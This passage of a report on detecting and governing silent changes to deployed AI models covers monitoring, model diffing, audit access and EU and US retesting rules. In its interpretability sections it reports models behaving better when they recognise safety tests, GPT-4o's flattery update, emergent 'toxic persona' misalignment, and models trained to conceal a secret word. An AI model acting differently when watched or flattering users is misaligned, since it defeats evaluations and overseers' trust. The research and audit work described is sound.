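An unannounced trial would be difficult to detect from one account. If a provider puts 5% of accounts into a trial and keeps them there, a monitor that uses a single account has a 95% chance of missing the trial, however many requests it sends. A monitor would need 59 independent accounts to have a 95% chance that at least one was included. Customers who share their results cover more accounts together, which is one reason to take a public thread of complaints seriously even when each complaint is weak evidence.

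A model working at lower effort usually produces fewer tokens and answers sooner, and the customer can track both signs for similar requests. Maier objects that Claude Code had hidden one of these signs. From February 2026, it no longer displayed the model's reasoning by default, and with that setting on, it also did not save the raw reasoning in the user's local transcripts. The maintainer said that omitting the reasoning summaries made answers faster and that users could turn them back on.

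Short probes would miss a change in how much of a long conversation the model can use. In July 2026 Codex users complained that OpenAI had reduced this limit for GPT-5.6 Sol from 372,000 tokens to 272,000. They found that the program summarised their sessions sooner and then lost track of earlier requirements, which is consistent with what Tibo's team had found about repeated compaction. According to the users, OpenAI replied that the higher limit had been using up subscriptions faster than intended and that the company planned to restore it. A 200-token probe fits within either limit, so anyone who depends on long sessions needs some long tests.

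### Whether a provider could recognise the test

All of this assumes that the provider treats test requests like any others. Maier argues that public benchmarks can't show whether it does. Their questions are well known, with fixed wording and a recognisable format, so a program could easily identify them. A service that already sets the effort for each request could then give these questions more computation than other requests.

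Consider two hypotheses. Under the first, the model is unchanged for everyone. Under the second, the provider has reduced the effort on ordinary requests but keeps it high for recognised tests. Both predict the same benchmark score *s*:

*P*(*s* | unchanged) = *P*(*s* | reduced except on tests).

Observing *s* therefore gives no reason to favour either hypothesis. The argument is sound, but it applies only to these two. A steady score is still evidence against a third hypothesis, that the model has become worse on every request, including the tests.

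Maier shows that a provider could raise its effort for a benchmark, but he gives no example of one that did, and he says explicitly that his argument is about measurement, not anyone's character. The Fable 5 safeguards make the possibility more concrete, because they show that a company can sort requests by subject and quietly answer some differently. But they were meant to weaken answers on a sensitive subject, and are not evidence that Anthropic or anyone else improves answers on tests.

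A customer can largely prevent the provider from favouring its tests by making them look like ordinary work. The ticket company can take complaints from its own log, with the personal details removed, and send them from its usual account, in the usual format, among the day's real tickets. Replacing some of the test tickets regularly also helps, because a request that arrives unchanged every hour for a year is easy to spot.

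Someone who suspects special treatment could also ask public benchmark questions in both their original wording and a careful rewording. If the model does much better on the originals, the cause may be special treatment, or the model may have seen those questions in training. A difference in reasoning tokens or response time would be another clue, but not proof.

### What to log, sample and escalate

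A log for live monitoring has to connect each request to its outcome. Besides technical details such as the model name and settings, the company should record the type and language of the ticket, the version of its own instruction, whether the ticket began a new session, and any refusal or fallback notice. It should add the outcome once it is known, such as a member of staff moving the ticket or the customer writing again. Complaints contain personal information, so the company should decide in advance who may read them and how long to keep them. It should also give customers an easy way to share a bad answer. Anthropic's difficulty in 2025 is a reason to do both.

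The company learns of most outcomes late or not at all, and some customers give up without writing again. Staff therefore need to check a sample of answers themselves. If the company receives 2,000 tickets a day, it might check the answers to 50 at random. After a month it would have checked about 1,500, enough to estimate an error rate of 6% to within about 1.2 percentage points.

A random sample contains few rare cases, so the company should also check extra tickets from small groups and every ticket that staff have moved. It should not add these to the random sample without weighting, or the error rate will look too high. If it checks 20 of the day's 100 Portuguese tickets, each one should count as five in the overall estimate. Tickets that staff moved are useful for finding faults but are little help in estimating how common those faults are.

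Reviewers should also be able to report an answer that seems odd but breaks no rule. OpenAI's testers thought GPT-4o seemed odd but had no category for reporting that. If three reviewers independently remark that the sorter now rarely marks anything urgent, someone should look into it that week, even if accuracy is steady.

Here is one way the company might respond to different signs:

| Sign | Response |
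|---|---|
| The probes change but outcomes stay the same | Check the test computer and the request log, then run the saved tickets within a few days |
| Outcomes worsen in one group but the probes stay the same | Read the affected tickets, check the mixture and recent edits, and send similar tickets to both the alias and the snapshot |
| Both change | Run the saved tickets the same day and move to the pinned snapshot if the loss exceeds the agreed limit |
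| Refusals or fallbacks increase | Send examples to the provider and route that kind of ticket to a person |
| One serious error, such as a threat of self-harm marked "low" | Have a person deal with it at once, whatever the averages are |

The thresholds should allow for the number of groups being watched. Suppose 40 Portuguese tickets arrive each week and staff normally move three of them (7.5%). One week they move nine. If nothing has changed, staff will still move nine or more by chance in about one week in 400. A company that watches 20 such groups should therefore expect a false alarm of this size about every 20 weeks. At that rate, it is reasonable for someone to spend an hour reading the nine tickets, but not to replace the model each time.

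A report to the provider should include the request numbers, the exact times, the account and host, and a few good and bad answers to similar tickets. Comparing the good answers with the bad ones helps an engineer see what the bad ones have in common, such as a single server. The company should save these examples before changing its prompt or moving to another model, since the fault may be impossible to reproduce later.

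Finding the cause can take weeks, but the company can protect its customers in the meantime. It can send tickets that contain two problems to a person, return to a pinned snapshot or add a temporary instruction, as OpenAI did on the Sunday night before it restored the old GPT-4o. Someone on duty should have the authority to make these changes without calling a meeting, and should have tried the switch at least once while nothing was wrong.

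## Compare internal representations where access allows

The tests and monitors described so far use only the served system's inputs and outputs. Two versions can give the same answers on every input tested and still do the task in different ways, and a customer may discover this only when a new kind of input arrives.

Suppose two image classifiers have to tell cows from camels. In every training and test picture, the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. One classifier has learned to recognise the animal and the other the background. They give the same label to every test picture, so comparing their answers on that test cannot tell them apart. But if shown a photo of a cow on a beach, the second classifier would label it a camel.

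In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many different models that do equally well on the ordinary test. They trained one image classifier 50 times, changing only the random seed. The 50 models averaged 75.9% accuracy on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated copies of the same pictures, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A model's score on the ordinary test barely predicted its score on the pixelated pictures.

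They found the same with language. They made 100 versions of a model that scores how similar two sentences are, again changing only the seeds. Every version's scores agreed well with human scores, but some versions tied occupations to men or women much more closely than others did. The correlation between these associations and US employment figures ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

These models are tiny and old by current standards, and the researchers measured only outputs, so it is an inference that the models use different cues internally. But the argument doesn't depend on model size. A test constrains a model only on the kinds of input the test contains, so a provider can retrain a model to the same score and end up with one that relies on different cues.

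### When the API returns the representation itself

Most APIs keep the internal pattern on the provider's servers. Embedding services are the exception. They take a text and return a list of numbers, called an embedding, in which texts with similar meanings point in similar directions. The company that sorts complaints could store the embeddings of old tickets in a search index and use them to find earlier cases like a new one. The usual measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors,

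cos(*u*, *v*) = *u* · *v* / (|*u*| |*v*|),

which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show what an update can do. Here the new model turns every vector by 90 degrees, so (*x*, *y*) becomes (−*y*, *x*):

| Text | Old vector | New vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stored ticket: "You charged me twice" | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
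| Stored ticket: "How do I change my address?" | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |
| New query: "The payment went out two times" | (0.8, 0.6) | (−0.6, 0.8) |

In the old model, the query has a similarity of 0.8 to the ticket about the double charge and 0.6 to the ticket about the address change. The new model gives the same two figures, so it is just as good. But the old and new vectors for any given text have a cosine of 0. If the company keeps its old index and sends the query to the new model, the similarity is −0.6 to the double charge ticket and 0.8 to the address change ticket. The search then returns the wrong ticket without reporting an error.

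An easy way to catch this is to re-embed a few stored texts each day and compare the results with the stored vectors. The cosine similarities should stay very close to 1. A test that only compared new vectors with each other would miss the rotation.

The straightforward fix is to re-encode the whole collection and rebuild the index, which is slow and expensive for a large collection. In *Drift-Adapter*, Vejendla (2025) instead trains a small transformation that maps new queries into the old space. In the example above, it would rotate each query back by 90 degrees. Real updates do more than rotate, so the fit is imperfect, but the adapter recovered 95–99% of the search quality of a full re-encoding and added less than 10 microseconds per query. The stored vectors still come from the old model, though, and *When the Bill Falls* (2026) argues that in a complete migration, reusing the old index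 only postpones the re-encoding.

A rotation can also happen inside a language model without any effect on its answers. If a layer's output *h* becomes *Rh*, where *R* is a rotation, and the weights *W* that read it become *WR*⁻¹, then

(*WR*⁻¹)(*Rh*) = *Wh*

for every input. So a difference in the internal numbers doesn't prove a difference in what the model does, just as matching answers don't prove that two models work alike. Anyone who compares two versions from inside has to work out which patterns correspond.

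### How a language model represents a task

Researchers have some idea of what these patterns contain, mostly from studying models they can download. One useful case to study is a prompt that teaches a task by example, such as a few pairs of opposites followed by a new word. *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) reports that the model often compresses the examples into a single vector, which then determines how it treats the new word.

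*Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) traced a similar vector to a small number of attention heads, the components that move information from one position in the text to another. When the researchers added the vector to the model's activity on a prompt with no examples, the model still carried out the task. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because changing the representation changed the answer. To some extent, they could also add two vectors together to trigger a more complex task.

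If the company's prompt contained a few sorted tickets, the model might represent its sorting rule as a vector of this kind, and an update could alter the vector without changing any saved ticket's label. But neither paper shows that a model condenses a long instruction with many conditions into one vector. Researchers are still testing how far the idea extends, and *Revisiting the Systematicity in Negation in the Era of In-Context Learning* (2026) tries to build a vector for understanding negated sentences and apply it to sentences the model has not seen.

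### Subtracting one version from another

Researchers call the comparison of two models' internals model diffing. The simplest method suits a model and its fine-tuned descendant, which usually stay close enough to compare number by number. For a text *z*, old weights *θ* and new weights *θ*′, the activation difference is

*δ*(*z*) = *h*(*z*; *θ*′) − *h*(*z*; *θ*).

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, using 33 test models that researchers had trained on something narrow, such as false facts about baking cakes. They ran 10,000 random web texts, unrelated to the training, through each model and its original, and averaged *δ* at each of the first five tokens.

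They then interpreted the average in two main ways. First, they inserted it into the model and looked at which words the model predicted next. For a model that had acquired a preference for cats from training only on lists of numbers, these words included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". Second, they added a multiple of the average to the model's activity as it wrote. When they asked the same model for a joke about a barista and a physicist, its response included a "cozy cat coffee".

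To measure how informative this was, the team gave the results to an AI agent based on GPT-5 and let it send up to five prompts to both models. The agent identified the broad subject of the training for 91% of the test models. An agent without the internal results did so for 39%, even with 50 prompts. For finer details of the training, the success rates were 30% with the internal results and 1% without them.

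Much of this success is probably an artefact of the training data. Each model's training examples all concerned one subject, so the model could reduce its errors by representing that subject all the time, even on unrelated text. When the researchers mixed in an equal amount of ordinary text, the agent's average grade no longer rose above 2 out of 5. Ordinary chat training left little or no trace. Commercial updates usually draw on a broad mixture of data, so the same method would probably reveal much less about them.

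Later methods compare models in other ways. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, used two models trained together, one to describe an internal pattern in words and the other to rebuild the pattern from that description. They applied this pair to the differences between the internal patterns of original models and those of versions trained to conceal a secret word. For most of those versions, the description revealed the word. The most informative tokens came before the user's prompt, so the fine-tuned model didn't have to generate any text. *Diff Mining* (2026) instead compares the original and fine-tuned models' scores for possible next tokens, on the grounds that earlier methods either require too many resources or work poorly on complex fine-tuning.

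### Crosscoders and their artefacts

Subtraction makes sense only if both versions use the same directions for the same concepts. A crosscoder doesn't need that assumption. It learns one dictionary of features for both models, with a separate direction for each feature in each model:

*h*(*z*; *θ*) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*z*) *d*ⱼ and *h*(*z*; *θ*′) ≈ Σⱼ *f*ⱼ(*z*) *d*′ⱼ.

Here *f*ⱼ is the strength of feature *j* on the text, which is zero for most features, and *d*ⱼ and *d*′ⱼ are its directions in the old and new models. The lengths of the two directions show where the feature belongs:

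*r*ⱼ = |*d*′ⱼ| / (|*d*ⱼ| + |*d*′ⱼ|).

A feature with lengths 2 and 2 has *r* = 0.5 and counts as shared. One with lengths 0.1 and 1.9 has *r* = 0.95 and looks new.

A feature that seems exclusive to the new model may not be new. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) found this in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, when they compared Google's small Gemma 2 2B before and after chat training. The original kind of crosscoder penalizes long directions to keep the number of active features low. If a concept is present but weak in the old model, the crosscoder may reduce the penalty by shrinking the concept's old direction to zero. It may also represent the concept in the old model through a different combination of features. In both cases, a shared concept looks like a product of the chat training. Most of the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat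 model failed a check for these two faults.

The researchers fixed this by dropping the penalty and keeping only the most active features in each batch of text. Most of the apparently exclusive features then passed the check, including one that responds to false statements by the user and several linked to refusals. The researchers also added the features to the old model's activity and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. Near the start of an answer, the more exclusive half of the features closed 50% of the gap between the two models' predictions, and the less exclusive half closed 6%. But over whole answers, the activity that the crosscoder failed to reconstruct accounted for at least as much of the difference as the features did, so a clean crosscoder result is weak evidence that nothing else changed.

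Crosscoders also tend to miss small changes, because a rare feature contributes little to the overall reconstruction. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) adds a training term for the difference between the models and stops the shared features from accounting for it. On ten narrowly trained models, it found features that strengthened or suppressed the trained behaviour when the researchers turned them up or down. It did about as well as the simpler subtraction method.

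A provider may also replace a model with one of a different design. In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) reserved part of the crosscoder's dictionary for each model and compared Meta's Llama 3.1 8B with Alibaba's Qwen3 8B. Without searching specifically for political features, they found one in Qwen that controls how closely its answers follow the Chinese Communist Party's line and one in Llama that produces claims of American superiority. On artificial data with known answers, the reserved features recovered more of the real differences but also produced more false alarms. Jiralerspong and Bricken accept this for safety audits, where missing a difference is worse than following a false lead. They also suggest that model diffing could have exposed the flattery in GPT-4o's April 2025 update before OpenAI released it.

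Training a crosscoder takes time, which would be awkward for a model like Composer that gets new weights every few hours. Kassem and colleagues used about 200 million tokens for each crosscoder. It takes less training to adapt an existing dictionary to each new checkpoint and track how each feature changes. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) uses this approach, which requires the checkpoints to share an architecture.

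### Comparisons of frontier models

The figures for model diffing so far come from open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. Outsiders can't run these methods on closed frontier models, so the main public evidence about those models comes from their developers.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI studied why GPT-4o became malicious on many subjects after training on bad advice in just one. They used a sparse autoencoder, the single-model forerunner of the crosscoder, with 2.1 million features. They ran 44 test prompts through GPT-4o before and after the training, ranked the features by how much their activity rose, and turned the top ones up and down. The feature with the strongest effect, which they named the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the original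 GPT-4o malicious, and turning it down made the retrained versions behave better.

The comparison also gave an early warning, because the feature became clearly more active when only 5% of the training data was bad and the score on OpenAI's misalignment test was still 0%. The score began to rise at 25% bad data for health advice and 75% for code. But Wang and colleagues already knew what behaviour to look for, and the training they studied was brief. They acknowledge that finding an unknown problem after a long and varied round of training would be harder. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026) adds a control model trained on harmless data from the same field, so that changes due to the field alone cancel out.

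The *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* describes how Anthropic ran an early snapshot and the final model through the same safety tests before release and compared their internal activity. Features related to fake or fictional content were among those whose activity rose most between the two snapshots. The final model's output also mentioned more often that it was being tested, and the model rarely did anything harmful in those cases.

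The company then suppressed features and other internal directions related to recognising a test. In 100 scenarios designed to tempt the model, the share of harmful actions rose from zero to as much as 8–9%, depending on the direction. Suppressing ten random features led to no harmful actions. The previous model, Claude Sonnet 4, acted harmfully in about 11% of the scenarios without any suppression. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests explained part of the new model's better score, but not all of it. Someone who saw only the two models' answers would have recorded an improvement without learning that test recognition contributed to it. Anthropic later reported that the internal representations of Claude Sonnet 5 could largely distinguish tests from real use, but that this had only modest effects on behaviour so far.

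### How much access an audit needs

An outside auditor usually can't make such comparisons. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that this makes audits much weaker. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the weights and internal activity, and train the model further. "Outside-the-box" access covers the training data, documentation and internal test results.

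Casper and colleagues mainly argue that queries can prove that a fault exists but not that it is absent, since nobody can try every input. An auditor with the weights can search for harmful inputs far more efficiently, and can train the model briefly to see whether a dangerous ability is only dormant. The paper also gives the example of a model that might flatter users according to their politics. If no classifier could predict from the model's internal activity whether a user was conservative or liberal, that would be stronger evidence against this kind of flattery than any number of sample conversations. But one classifier's failure may only mean that the auditor chose a poor one.

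Developers worry that wider access could leak weights or trade secrets, which would help competitors and perhaps criminals. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access (testing from outside) as the necessary minimum because it gives direct evidence about the particular system under audit, works with any design and avoids some of the risks of stronger access. An auditor who has examined a file of weights still doesn't know whether the provider is serving that file, or what other components surround it. A thorough audit would therefore need both black-box access and access to the model's internals.

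Casper and colleagues describe several arrangements between a public API and a copy of the weights:

| Arrangement | What the auditor can do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Limited internal data through an API | See token probabilities or some internal activity | Rules out many methods |
| Remote analysis | Run their own programs on the model without copying it | Some results could let someone reconstruct the weights |
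| Mock model | Develop a test on a stand-in, then submit it to run on the real one | Developer must build and maintain the stand-in |
| Secure room at the company | Examine everything on site | Costly, since the auditors have to be there |

Contracts can add confidentiality duties and rules on conflicts of interest, as they do in financial auditing. Casper and colleagues think these measures could reduce the risk of leaks to a level that companies already accept from their own staff. They concede that nobody has yet designed an API that is both secure and flexible enough for a rigorous audit. They also suggest a procedure for settling disputes when a developer objects to a request.

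Remote analysis would work well for comparing versions. An auditor could submit a program that runs the same prompts through the old and new snapshots and returns only the features that changed most, while both sets of weights stay on the provider's servers. The provider would have to keep the old weights after it stopped serving them.

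## Decide which changes call for disclosure or new testing

When an update made GPT-4o flatter its users in April 2025, OpenAI rewrote the hidden instructions late on a Sunday night and restored the previous model about two days later. A rule that required a full safety evaluation before every change would have delayed both repairs. Cursor could not have followed such a rule while it was giving Composer new weights every five hours. During a week-long evaluation, it would have released 33 newer versions.

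If nobody retests a model after its release, the published evaluations gradually stop describing the system that answers requests. A workable rule has to single out the changes that matter, with much less effort than a full evaluation takes.

### Three triggers

Abraham and Bucknall argue that current rules depend on phrases such as "material change" and "substantial modification" but rarely connect them to anything measurable. They propose three triggers, each with its own duty.

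Under the capability trigger, the provider must repeat the full safety evaluation if a change moves the system's score on a set of benchmarks by more than a fixed amount, significantly alters what it refuses on a fixed set of safety tests, or gives it a new dangerous ability.

The drift trigger applies when the pattern of the system's answers to a large set of prompts changes by more than a calibrated limit. For example, answers might begin to break the required format more often under the same model name. The provider must then update its documentation.

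The component trigger requires no measurement. A provider that changes the hidden instructions, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, tokenizer or computation allowed per answer must log the change and disclose it within a set period. The disclosure can come after the change, so providers can make urgent repairs without waiting to disclose them.

The spring 2026 changes to Claude Code show how the triggers would work together. Anthropic would have had to log both the lower reasoning effort and the 25-word limit. It could not have logged the caching bug, because it hadn't noticed it, but the drift trigger might have caught the bug if someone had run long sessions through Claude Code itself.

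The proposal's component trigger covers only the parts around the model. A provider would therefore have to disclose a corrected comma in the hidden instructions, but could retrain the model without disclosing it as long as the new weights stayed within the capability and drift limits. Adding the weights and their numerical precision to the list of components would be a simple fix.

### Cost, thresholds and tuning to the test

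Abraham and Bucknall expect providers to object that the triggers would raise their costs, expose them to more audits and limit their freedom to make changes. They reply that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing changes and retesting, though they do not claim that AI carries the same risks. They do not estimate the cost, which would depend partly on how often a trigger went off by chance.

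Suppose a regulator sets the capability trigger at a change of five points on a 500-question test, and a provider whose model scores about 80% releases a new version every five hours, or 1,752 times a year. If each version answers the same questions as the last, and 55 answers switch between right and wrong by chance, the standard deviation of the change in score is

√55 / 500 ≈ 1.5 points.

A five-point change would then happen by chance about once a year. If each version gets new questions, the differences between the questions add noise and the standard deviation rises to

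√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) ≈ 2.5 points.

The provider would then face about 84 false triggers a year, each requiring a full evaluation.

This matters because Abraham and Bucknall suggest new questions as one remedy for another problem, providers tuning their models to the test. A provider could keep its model's refusals steady on a known set of safety questions while its refusals on other questions changed. Rotating the questions, or letting qualified outsiders use private ones, would make this harder, though Abraham and Bucknall accept that neither would prevent it. The provider can avoid the extra noise by testing both the old and new versions on each new set of questions, but this requires keeping the old version available.

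Choosing a threshold is partly a value judgement about which behaviours matter and how much change is acceptable. Abraham and Bucknall leave that judgement to regulators and offer thresholds only as illustrations. They also leave open which earlier version to compare with, which may matter more than the exact threshold. If the refusal rate on dangerous requests fell by a hundredth of a point with each release, no single release would cross the threshold, but the rate would fall by 17.5 points in a year. Comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation would catch the cumulative fall.

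### A safe harbour for outside testing

Outsiders could not check whether a provider had obeyed the triggers if its contract barred them from testing. Abraham and Bucknall therefore want regulators to protect people who benchmark a service in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider within a set period. They point to comparable protections in copyright law, financial regulation and whistleblower law.

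Two of these conditions could cause problems. If testers had to notify the provider before they began, the provider could recognise their requests and treat them differently, so it would be better to require notice afterwards. A ban on commercial purposes could exclude the company that sorts complaints, even though it has an obvious reason to check the service it pays for.

### The European Union's rules for high-risk systems

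The EU's AI Act comes closest to imposing a legal duty to retest, but only for high-risk AI systems. These include safety components of regulated products, and systems used for listed purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. Their providers must carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements for accuracy, robustness, human oversight and other matters. Sorting customer complaints is not a listed purpose, so these rules would not require anyone to retest the ticket sorter.

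*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a paper by the think tank CERRE, whose members include Apple and Microsoft, explains when a provider must repeat the assessment. Article 3(23) of the Act defines a substantial modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan for in the first assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alter the purpose for which the provider assessed it. A substantially modified system counts as a new one. If another company made the modification, that company becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

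The explanatory note to the Act seems to set a lower threshold. The European Commission's *Recital 128* refers to a change that "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties, so a provider that finds a possible effect on compliance cannot be sure whether it has to reassess the system.

CERRE considers a retailer that buys a high-risk system to rank applicants for entry-level jobs. If the retailer also uses it to judge existing staff for promotion, and adds attendance records and video analysis, the change is probably substantial. It is harder to decide when the retailer periodically retrains the system on the latest twelve months of applications, when it lowers the score needed for the shortlist, or when the vendor installs a newer general-purpose model and the system's accuracy changes significantly.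 Whether a change is substantial depends largely on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives providers a reason to write that assessment broadly.

A change to one AI system can also cause harm through another that nobody has modified. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses one AI system to estimate the risk of surgery and passes the estimate to other systems that advise on anaesthetics and watch for deterioration on the ward. The vendor recalibrates the first system under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But "high risk" now describes a different group of patients, so the ward system may set its alarms wrongly. This can happen even if no single system has had a substantial modification.

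#### Systems that continue to learn

Article 43(4), reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, whether the provider intends to distribute the modified system further or the current user keeps using it. But changes to a system that continues to learn after release do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and described them in the technical documentation.

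It isn't clear whether a model retrained like Composer would qualify. The recital describes learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out", whereas Cursor tests each new checkpoint before deciding whether to release it. The distinction may not matter much, because the definition of a substantial modification excludes changes planned for in the first assessment. Either way, the provider would have to state limits in advance and stay within them.

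The exception could also let a long series of small changes escape review. CERRE suggests periodically checking whether these changes add up to a substantial modification, but warns of the extra burden. It otherwise wants the rules to exclude routine updates, to avoid discouraging providers from improving their systems.

CERRE also finds it unclear how the Act treats A/B tests. The Act exempts research and testing before release, but not tests in real-world conditions. It has a procedure for testing high-risk systems in those conditions, which requires a plan, registration and the consent of the people involved, but it has no such procedure for general-purpose models. If a provider sends some of its users' requests to an unfinished version, it may consider this research, but a regulator may consider it a release.

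#### The new dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems used for the listed purposes and to 2 August 2028 for systems covered by product safety laws. It left the definition of a substantial modification unchanged.

Systems already on the market before those dates are exempt until their design changes significantly, but providers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. This gives the provider of an old hiring tool a reason to avoid major improvements, since one could trigger all the duties. For this exemption, the regulation refers to "significant changes" rather than a "substantial modification", but Recital 177 of the original Act treats the two as equivalent in substance.

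Providers of high-risk systems must also monitor them after release, under a plan that forms part of the technical documentation. Monitoring could reveal a fault that no deliberate change caused. The Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for these plans, which leaves companies three months before the first deadline.

### The European Union's rules for general-purpose models

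A separate chapter of the Act covers providers of general-purpose models. It has applied since 2 August 2025, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, a copy of the consolidated text. Providers must keep their technical documentation, including test results, up to date and give current information to companies that build on their models. If a model poses systemic risk, meaning that its most advanced abilities could cause large-scale harm, the provider must also evaluate it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents.

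This chapter has no equivalent of Article 43(4). As CERRE points out, a general-purpose system usually has no first conformity assessment and no single intended purpose, so there is nothing to compare a change with.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025 that most of the largest providers have signed, requires signatories to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk, explaining why the risks are acceptable. A signatory must update the report when it has reason to think the explanation no longer holds, for example because further training, new tools or more computation per answer have made the model more capable. If it makes such a change deliberately, it must finish the update before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. The Code therefore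 covers some changes outside the weights, but the full reports go to the regulator, and customers may see only a summary or nothing.

Abraham and Bucknall also mention a computation threshold in the Commission's guidelines. They connect it to Article 25, which covers high-risk systems. The guidelines use it mainly to decide when a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes the provider of a new one. The indicative figure is a third of the computation used to train the original model. A provider's own later training normally counts as part of the same model's lifecycle. As Abraham and Bucknall's criticism implies, a new filter or hidden instruction could never reach the threshold, because it uses no training computation.

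A company that puts a general-purpose model into a high-risk product needs its supplier to tell it when the model changes. The Act requires the two to agree in writing on the information and technical access the company needs to comply, and the 2026 regulation added fines for breaking this duty. CERRE notes that the Act otherwise contains little on how companies in the chain should tell one another about modifications. The company should write a notice period for model changes into the contract.

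### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A capable model trained with less computation falls outside the law.

A developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and any role outside evaluators played.

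The law does not define "substantially modified", but it requires the larger developers to explain in a published safety framework how they decide when a modification is big enough to require a new report. This avoids fixing a number in law that might soon be out of date. These developers must also follow their own frameworks, so the state can hold them to what they wrote. But a developer can choose a lenient standard, and two companies can make the same change with only one having to report it.

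New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Amendments in 2026 made it similar to California's law, including the requirement to report on new and substantially modified models. The RAISE Act gives large developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, compared with 15 days in California. Both laws target catastrophic harm, so a bug that made a programming agent forgetful would normally not count as an incident in either state.

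### Approving a range of changes in advance

US medical-device law deals with the dilemma by letting the regulator approve some changes before the manufacturer makes them. Since the end of 2022, manufacturers have been able to submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) along with a device. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can later make the changes described in it without a new submission.

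FDA guidance from December 2024 recommends that a manufacturer's plan for changing the AI software in a medical device have three parts. It should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain, test and release each one, and assess the benefits and risks. The plan can cover automatic changes as well as those made by staff, but the device must keep its intended use.

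A company might sell software that flags possible strokes on brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from two new makes of scanner, as long as the software still finds at least 90% of the strokes in a reserved set of scans and its detection rate falls by no more than two percentage points in any age group. If a retrained version found 93% overall but did four points worse for patients over 80, the company could not release it under the plan. A version that read chest scans would need a new submission because it would have a different use.

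The comparison with general-purpose models is weak in one respect, because the stroke software has a single task, a test with answers that doctors can agree on, and an approved version to compare with. A general-purpose model has thousands of uses, and no provider could describe acceptable performance for all of them in advance. An update that helps programmers may give worse results to a company that uses the model to sort complaints.

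A provider could still make narrower promises. It might commit to releasing only versions that refuse at least 98% of a reserved set of requests for help with weapons and that score no higher than a fixed limit on a test of dangerous abilities. Cursor's process already resembles such a plan in some ways. It makes the same kind of change each time and blocks a checkpoint if the tests show a significant regression, but nobody outside the company approved the tests.

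The idea works better for the companies that build on these models. The retailer's vendor knows what its hiring tool is for and can set accuracy limits for each group of applicants before considering a new model. If the vendor pins a snapshot, it can run the tests before switching. Article 43(4) gives high-risk systems a similar option, but with less outside control than in the United States, because providers of hiring tools assess conformity themselves.

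### Records that change with the system

An approved plan covers only expected changes. For the rest, people need a record of what the provider changed, why, and what happened afterwards. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a record for systems that providers keep updating. One reason it gives is that "learned task representations often lie behind external interfaces (such as static APIs)", while the models behind those interfaces may change.

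The six sections of a Reward Report cover basic details, what the system is meant to optimise, the people and institutions it affects, how it works, how the provider tested it, and how the provider will maintain it. The maintenance section sets a date for the next review and lists events that would bring it forward, such as a safety metric crossing a limit or a request from a group with the right to demand an audit. It also contains a changelog in which the provider explains each update in light of earlier reports.

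The main difference between this form and an ordinary list of releases is the section on optimisation. There the provider lists the measures that training rewards separately from those it only monitors, and describes any known ways a system could earn the reward without doing its job. For the GPT-4o update, OpenAI would have listed thumbs-up ratings as a rewarded measure. The form would then have prompted it to name a separate check, and a test for flattery would have been an obvious choice, though a form can't guarantee that anyone thinks of the right check.

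Gilbert and colleagues worked with Meta's designers on a report for BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in August 2022 so that it could improve through conversation with the public. They distinguish three kinds of feedback in the chatbot. First, its language model, which has 175 billion weights, responds to what a user has just written. Second, users can mark an answer as inappropriate or out of context, and Meta can use those marks in later training. Third, Meta released data for other researchers, whose work could influence future chatbots.

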